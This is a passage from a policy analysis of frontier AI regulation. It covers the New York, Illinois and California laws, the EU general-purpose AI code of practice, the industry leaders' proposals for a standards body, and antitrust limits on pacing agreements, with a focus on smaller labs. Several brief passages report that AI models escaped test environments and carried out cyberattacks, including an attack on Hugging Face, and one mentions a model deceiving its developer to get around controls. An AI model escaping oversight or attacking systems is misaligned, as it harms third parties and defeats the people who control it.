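The New York State Senate's amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the costs. But the law does not let officials reject the statement on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous. Officials can write further rules on reporting and publication, so the burden could grow without another vote in the legislature. Universities in New York are exempt when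 doing academic research.

The main addition in Illinois is an annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and examines whether the company has substantially complied with its duties. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework.

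The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in those states as well as everywhere else. That is plausible for companies above the laws' thresholds, but it does not mean that labs below them have to meet that standard.

### Amodei's claim about smaller competitors

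In August 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics of his company's policy work in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and SB 1047, on which it was ambivalent. He said both "completely exempt" companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost. He said the threshold in SB 53 was $500 million and that Anthropic had objected to the lower one in SB 1047.

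Amodei is right about Alder. He overstates SB 53's exemption for Birch, which still has to publish a report, disclose incidents and protect its safety staff. But those duties are light, and the civil penalty does not apply to Birch. A lab like this avoids nearly all of the expensive work.

SB 53 appears to do little to slow the leading developers. No official has to approve a model before its release, and a developer can publish its report the day it releases the model. The law delays a release only if the developer's own framework does. The leading developers had also written their frameworks before the law required them, so their extra costs were mostly for reporting and legal work.

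The maximum penalty is small for them too. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, while Cedar would need about fifteen hours to take in the same amount.

Smaller labs benefit from SB 53 mainly because they avoid its compliance costs. The law also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, which could help them more directly. That part takes effect only if the state funds it.

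According to Kahn, the investor David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Sacks also warns that a regulatory agency would make models wait in a queue for approval. None of the three state laws creates such a queue, and a start-up below both thresholds has no obligations under them, so his criticism is stronger against a future approval system than against these laws.

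Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison is limited because frontier AI, unlike a restaurant, requires $100 million in computing. That cost already keeps most companies out, and a framework costs little by comparison.

### What it costs to cross the line

The duties do not rise gradually as a lab grows. If Birch's revenue grows from $80 million to $501 million in one year, it needs a framework at the start of the next year. The wait until January gives it some warning, and Illinois allows a newly large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins. But neither California nor New York phases in the framework requirement.

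A company can also exceed the revenue threshold because of who owns it, since the test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A small research lab inside Samsung would count as large as soon as it began training a frontier model, even if it had never sold anything. An independent start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few sales would be in Birch's position. Revenue is easier to check than wealth, but it is a poor guide to what such a start-up can afford.

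Like other fixed costs, the audit takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies that have to pay for it, those with revenue just above $500 million. If an audit cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, a lab with revenue of $510 million would spend about 0.6% of it on the audit. A developer with revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.02%, even if its audit cost five times as much. A short framework with few promises should be cheaper to audit than a long one, which would narrow the gap but also reward labs for promising less.

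The states' fees could widen the gap again. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running the law, but neither statute specifies what the share is proportional to. A company just over the threshold will pay very little if officials divide the cost in proportion to revenue, but as much as Google if they divide it equally.

Even so, $3 million is only 3% of the $100 million training cost that SB 1047 used as its threshold. An expense of that size is unlikely to stop a lab that is already training frontier models.

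### Whether the thresholds will stay where they are

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and must listen to academics, industry and open-source developers. The legislature would then have to pass any change.

The thresholds have moved in both directions. An earlier version of New York's law would have covered some models that cost as little as $5 million if developers made them by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Lawmakers dropped that rule, which helped smaller labs. But a bill in Michigan would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous year. It would also require outside audits. CSIS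 describes the bill as far from approval, but it shows that the exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million is not settled.

A fixed threshold can also reach more labs without a new vote, because more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above that level, from OpenAI and xAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union's lower threshold already covers the second group. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher, since developers often keep the figures private and Epoch has to estimate them.

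### Whether exempt labs will have to comply anyway

A lab below the thresholds might still need a framework if its customers ask for one. Airia (2026) predicts that the duties in SB 315 will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". The company sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in the prediction, which is not evidence that buyers are asking for frameworks. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, writes that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens. He does not name the start-ups or quantify the burden, but he reasonably suggests judging an exemption by what companies experience.

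European websites favoured large vendors for a while after the GDPR took effect, so the concern is serious. A bank choosing between Cedar and Alder could read Cedar's published framework and risk summaries, and from 2028 an auditor's report as well. Alder would have no equivalent unless it chose to produce one. It could publish a simple framework based on METR's template for less capable models. That might satisfy the bank at a fraction of Cedar's cost, but Alder would still be paying for a document that the legislature had deliberately not required.

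### The first year of SB 53

There is still little public information about SB 53. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, noted after the law took effect that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system. In the meantime, developers were to use the contact details on the office's website.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first summary of them, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027. It may not contain much, because the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the attack hurt no one and was not a catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to report it only if a model had deceived the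 company to get around its controls. The deception would also have had to materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. One of those choices is what to measure. The attorney general will publish a summary of reports from employees, and the Department of Technology will review the law's definitions. The law does not require them or the Office of Emergency Services to ask whether labs like Alder are losing customers or writing frameworks because buyers demand them.

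## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models than the American state laws and has no exemption for developers with low revenue. It applies to "providers", the companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Providers must generally document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

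Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. CSIS points out that the Act describes these duties broadly and does not explain how to comply. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage a code of practice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

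The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, though SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes that providers have until 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

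### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Outsiders can estimate that number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, so training on each token takes about 2.94 × 10^11 operations. The model would reach the EU's threshold after about 34 trillion tokens and the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations after about 340 trillion.

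Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Judging by that figure, Mistral's Large 4 could plausibly be above the European threshold but is very unlikely to be above the American one. Settling the question would require knowing how many tokens Mistral actually used, which the company may not have published. The formula can also miss some of the computation in later stages of training.

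The AI Office can designate a model trained with less computation than the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not one. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model's weights does not remove the duties. Alder, the invented lab that used 5 × 10^25 operations and had revenue of $40 million, would have all four of the additional duties in Europe, although it had no duties in California.

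### What the code borrowed and what it added

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety chapter into ten commitments. A provider first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, the provider then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The provider normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, with test results, sample outputs and the reasons for proceeding.

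Every provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The first three, but not manipulation, match the consensus the Frontier Model Forum described among its American members.

| Duty | Leading developers' frameworks | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Levels of dangerous capability, often in words that are hard to measure | Measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, plus a safety margin |
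| Testing by outsiders | Not one of the nine common elements in METR's comparison | Independent evaluators test for systemic risks, with two exceptions |
| Reporting incidents | Not one of METR's nine elements | Reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The thresholds clearly came from the companies' frameworks, but the code requires measurable conditions, which Stelling and colleagues often found missing from those frameworks. It also requires each provider to estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its current models. Each provider chooses its own tiers, however, so a measurable threshold could still be lenient.

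The code allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, then in February 2026 dropped its own pledge to pause. It might still satisfy the code by arguing that its risks are acceptable, but it would have to justify that to the AI Office.

Outside testing was the most disputed addition. CSIS reports that it is optional under the Act and that companies said the code went too far. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version still requires outside testing, except when the model is similar to one already judged safe or when the provider has searched early and cannot find qualified evaluators. Some leading developers already had outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntary agreements with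 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Once a model is on sale, the provider must also give independent researchers free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The provider may not retaliate against researchers for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules.

A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. It must also keep a log that explains every change to its framework.

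### Who took part in the drafting

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work. Three of them chaired the groups responsible for the safety chapter: Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

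Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justified this by calling them "the main addressees of the Code" and promised to share the minutes with everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen American companies were nearly half of those invited. Smaller European developers, including Mistral, were also involved. The roughly 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders told the campaigners that these organisations never received the minutes.

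Civil society groups found it much harder to be heard in the larger meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or post comments. They had long asked for their own workshop but did not get one until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

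Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied partly on anonymous sources, but others made similar complaints. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to a late version of the text. Google, however, told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

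The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had several large technology companies as paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. That gave them less power than the chairs, although a summary can affect which comments the chairs notice.

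Most of the recorded objections came from rights groups, writers and publishers. Small firms that only used other companies' models were also excluded from the workshops, but the investigation records no separate complaint from small developers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in early 2025 that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, rather than regulation.

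### What changed between drafts

The second draft required providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording to make this optional, and the third draft did so. The third draft also relaxed the copyright rules by replacing a duty to investigate datasets bought from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. The American government was pressing for weaker rules too. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the American mission in Brussels had written to the Commission to object to the code.

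The timing and the shared wording suggest that lobbying led to the change, but there was also a legal argument for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Under the final code, providers are to consider discrimination when they look for systemic risks, but it is not one of the four risks they must always assess.

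The code moved away from Cohere's approach, which covers illegal discrimination but has no capability thresholds. If Cohere provides a model with systemic risk, the code requires it to write thresholds for the leading developers' priorities, regardless of how it handles its own priorities.

### What smaller firms can skip

The code has lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category. Under EU definitions, the first group has fewer than 250 employees and the second fewer than 750, with limits on turnover or assets as well. These firms can:

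- give less detail in their reports on models, as far as their size makes this necessary;
- put one board member in charge of overseeing risk, instead of a committee;
- have the board review risk management periodically, without a separate internal audit function;
- ask the AI Office for help with outside testing and researchers' access, though the office does not have to provide it.

These rules address some of the problems of a fifty-person lab that cannot staff an independent audit team, but they do not excuse it from the tests. The lab still needs people who know both AI evaluation and the field relevant to the danger, such as biology. The code suggests a doctorate or three years' experience as a guide to who is qualified.

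A second set of exemptions depends on the model. A provider can skip outside testing for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" on that risk compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not introduce a materially different way for the harm to occur. If the model qualifies on every risk, the provider is also exempt from updating its report every six months.

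The reference model can be one released before the code appeared or one that has been through the full assessment, but the provider must know enough about how the model works. Under the code, companies are presumed to meet this condition for their own models, so Google can compare a modest new Gemini with an older one. A newcomer cannot use Gemini as its reference because it cannot see Gemini's weights or design. An open-weight model might qualify if its developer has disclosed enough about it. Otherwise, the newcomer must pay for a full assessment that an established company could partly avoid. Help with testing costs would reduce the newcomer's bill but would not remove this disadvantage.

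Labs behind the frontier gain more from the security rules, which exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. When Mistral published Large 4, it therefore exempted competitors' less capable models from the code's requirements for protecting weights.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several much smaller European firms. Many of the small signatories probably need only the transparency and copyright chapters, so their signatures are weak evidence that they could afford to comply with the safety chapter.

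xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. The list also has none of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A company that does not sign must meet the same legal duties by "alternative adequate means". According to Nemitz and Oueslati, it must put considerable effort into showing that its own methods of assessing and reducing risk work as well as those in the code. The Commission says that signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty. This gives a small lab such as Alder good reason to sign, since it can less easily afford lawyers to defend a different approach than Meta can. The AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) described a third route, in which a company that followed a future European technical standard would be presumed to comply.

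The code may also explain why Mistral can be a signatory without a public framework. A provider must show its full framework to the AI Office, but has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, while one with turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 37.5% of its annual turnover. The Commission can impose smaller fines, but a small firm's lawyers still have to consider the maximum.

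In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first, on safety, security and outside testing, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48 adds that Chinese companies were among those contacted. Mätzler, who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, and that its "simple" requests were not so simple.

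The next requests concerned the cyberattacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official replied that it applies if the model escapes and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The code covers development before release, so a signatory may have promised more than the Act requires.

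In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

### Whether the code has cost smaller labs much

No smaller provider is known to have withdrawn a model from Europe or delayed one because of the safety chapter, and there is no published figure for what compliance costs such a company. Mistral launched Large 4 two months after enforcement began. However, companies may have abandoned plans without saying so, and the names of the 30 or so firms that fell behind on their training summaries are secret.

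The code allows a rough estimate of the minimum cost of testing. It suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests. If a lab assigned three people to each of the four mandatory risks for that long, the work would take 240 person-days, or €240,000 at an assumed €1,000 a day. The 10^25 operations that bring a model under these rules would cost about $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each. The basic tests would add less than 2% to that computing cost.

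Uplift trials, outside evaluators, security and monitoring could multiply that figure. The tests could also delay a release by about a month if the lab could not run them alongside other work. The cost and delay look burdensome but not prohibitive for a lab that can already afford the training run. They would be a heavier burden for a lab whose cheaper model the AI Office had designated.

### Whether Europe made the standard

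The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The leading developers supplied the basic method of thresholds, tests and safeguards. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies already did, and CSIS says the comparison showed a great deal of alignment.

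Some of the people who worked on the code also worked on the American rules. CSIS notes that Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he helped lead work on the code.

Europe gave company practice legal force, but it also added outside testing, deadlines for reporting incidents, a fourth mandatory risk and a public authority that can see the full framework. Companies had resisted some of these additions. A small lab that starts from METR's sample framework is therefore copying a text that comes more from a public process in Brussels than from Anthropic. Europe set standards for supervision but had less influence over how companies measure danger.

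The leading developers also keep some influence over the code's future requirements. The code often calls for providers to use at least the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best. If the largest companies develop a more expensive test and it becomes the norm, a smaller lab may have to match it even if the code's text stays the same. The lab can propose a cheaper method if it can show that the method works as well. If it has signed the code, it can make that case in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that works on applying the code consistently.

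## The leaders' proposals for a standards body

In June and July 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for rules that would apply to every leading developer. Until then, their frameworks had affected other labs mostly because those labs imitated them or because laws borrowed from them. A standards body could write one set of tests for everyone. Under two of the three plans, a model that failed the tests could not go on sale in the United States.

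Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares each leader's plan to an existing institution. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a model like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman's model is international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

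| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | A government agency, or licensed evaluators working to official standards | A US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others | The new body, at first in consultation with the leading labs |
| Who pays | Developers hire their evaluators | Open | Mostly the industry |
| Who decides | The government | Open | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight |
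| Who is covered | Developers above a computing threshold and a size threshold | Countries and companies that take part | Any model that reaches set benchmark scores |

### Amodei's testing regime

Amodei argued in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws such as California's SB 53 are no longer enough. He wants a qualified third party to test each frontier model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism.

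Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title, would cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and that either have more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Alder and Birch, the invented labs with revenue of $40 million and $80 million, would be exempt unless they spent that much on research. The spending test closes a gap in California's law, which treats a start-up with billions from investors and few sales as small. It could also cover Mistral if training Large 4 took more than 10^25 operations and the company spends enough on research.

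Penalties would increase with repeated violations and depend on a company's global revenue, so they would burden large and small developers more evenly than California's flat maximum of $1 million does.

Testing costs would not scale in the same way. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, each covered developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. Anthropic also suggests rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a company cannot choose the most lenient one. It proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on capabilities, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. An efficient small lab would then depend on the revenue and spending tests for its exemption.

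This plan has no board on which smaller labs could hold a seat. They could lobby Congress or comment on an agency's draft rules, but the leading developers could do the same with more staff.

For other countries, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible standards. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. He says each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Less closely aligned countries could join once they were ready to meet the coalition's standards. A country that joined late would have to adopt standards that others had set, and its need for chips would be a strong reason to accept them.

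### Altman's forum and the lunch at Evian

Altman's idea reached heads of government before he published it. On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders held a working lunch on AI at their summit in Evian, France. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Meta's Alexandr Wang and Salesforce's Marc Benioff among the guests, along with the heads of two smaller labs, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Cohere. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, treasury and commerce.

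An OpenAI official said Altman was the first chief executive to speak, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The official also said Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot legally bind them.

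OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a US-led forum for democratic countries. He said standards would be a pathway to "continued access to the frontier models". Continued access mattered to the guests because the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models the week before.

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. The other companies represented at the lunch did not immediately respond when Axios asked what they had discussed. Mensch and Gomez attended, which gave smaller labs more representation than they have had at the Frontier Model Forum, but Lehane's account doesn't show that either of them agreed.

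Altman set out the plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives, independent experts and others would take part. Neither SiliconANGLE's nor Axios's account of the article mentions a budget or a voting rule.

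Those missing details would decide how much influence a country like Canada or South Korea had. A country with a vote on the content of the standards could help set them, while one that could only accept them or lose access to the models would be in much the same position as a business customer facing a supplier's terms.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall and a co-author replied that a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise alone. They still want a global agency, because they think the technology is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

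OpenAI published a separate plan for American law on 2 June. It would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI says such rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this protection "asserted rather than engineered". She writes that audits and evaluations would still impose an entry cost on start-ups reaching the frontier tier, and that OpenAI has left open where the threshold would be and who would pay.

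### Hassabis's industry-funded body

Hassabis set out the most detailed plan for a new institution on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a body for AI modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by the AI industry. FINRA is funded by the brokerage industry and writes rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

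The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would share it for testing up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

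Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the watchdog's board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hopes it will be working before the end of the year.

Hassabis would exempt models that score below the benchmarks, such as those from start-ups or universities. But his proposal doesn't consider company size, so Alder would have to submit its model if it scored high enough, even with revenue of only $40 million. The body would update the benchmarks as AI improves, which could keep a small lab exempt for years unless it caught up with the leaders.

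The voluntary phase could affect smaller labs too. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". However carefully a lab works, it can earn the label only by building a model that meets the benchmarks. If hospitals and banks came to treat the label as a sign of safety, exempt labs could lose business to tested ones. The label would then be a de facto standard before any law required it.

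The open-source seats offer a smaller lab its best chance of influence, but much depends on who designs the tests. Hassabis says the body would at first develop them in consultation with the leading labs, and later build its own tests that the labs had not seen. The companies consulted early would help decide what counts as dangerous and how to measure it, and labs that reached the frontier later would inherit those choices.

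Foreign developers would have to pass the tests to reach American users, but Hassabis's essay mentions no seats on the body for foreign governments. He hopes the American effort will be a starting point for shared international standards. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, thinks the body could become the global standard-setter in practice, much as many countries' drug regulators already rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration.

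FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief said FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

These critics worry that an industry-funded regulator is too lenient with the firms that pay for it, while smaller AI labs worry that it would be too strict with newcomers. Both problems arise when a large firm can treat a fine as a running cost and keep breaking the rules, while a small firm has to comply in full.

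### Where the American plan stands

Hassabis's proposal quickly won support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, who opposes licensing AI models, saw merit in it. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind. According to Kahn's summary, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, the president's chief of staff was considering it, and the SEC would oversee the new body.

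There is no known announcement that the White House has adopted the plan. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's report *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

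All six signatories are American, and none is a smaller lab. Cohere and Mistral have no obligations under the accord, but their customers have another list of practices to compare them with.

Amodei was still asking for binding rules two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law under which public agencies or licensed evaluators would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would apply the law only to frontier companies and let states add stricter rules. He said self-regulation was not enough because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

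### The pacing essay and competition law

The November essay was a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September, in which Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, his two main reasons were that companies were using AI to build more capable AI ever faster, and that OpenAI's models had escaped a test in July and attacked Hugging Face.

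Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, then industry and democratic governments would together regulate the pace of development, and then the United States would coordinate with China on safety. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei also asked for a waiver to let companies discuss joint limits, because competitors cannot agree to slow down without legal risk under American law. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

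The legal obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause could well look like one, argues Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

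The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides alone to stop, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, they have a better defence than with a formal pact, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had a deal.

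Courts may not accept safety as an excuse either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient if the aim were to prevent a catastrophe that would harm the general public, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

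### When a joint standard breaks the law

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to joint standards, because a common standard can make products safer and more compatible. But companies may also use a standard against a competitor, a problem the Supreme Court addressed in two 1980s cases about safety codes.

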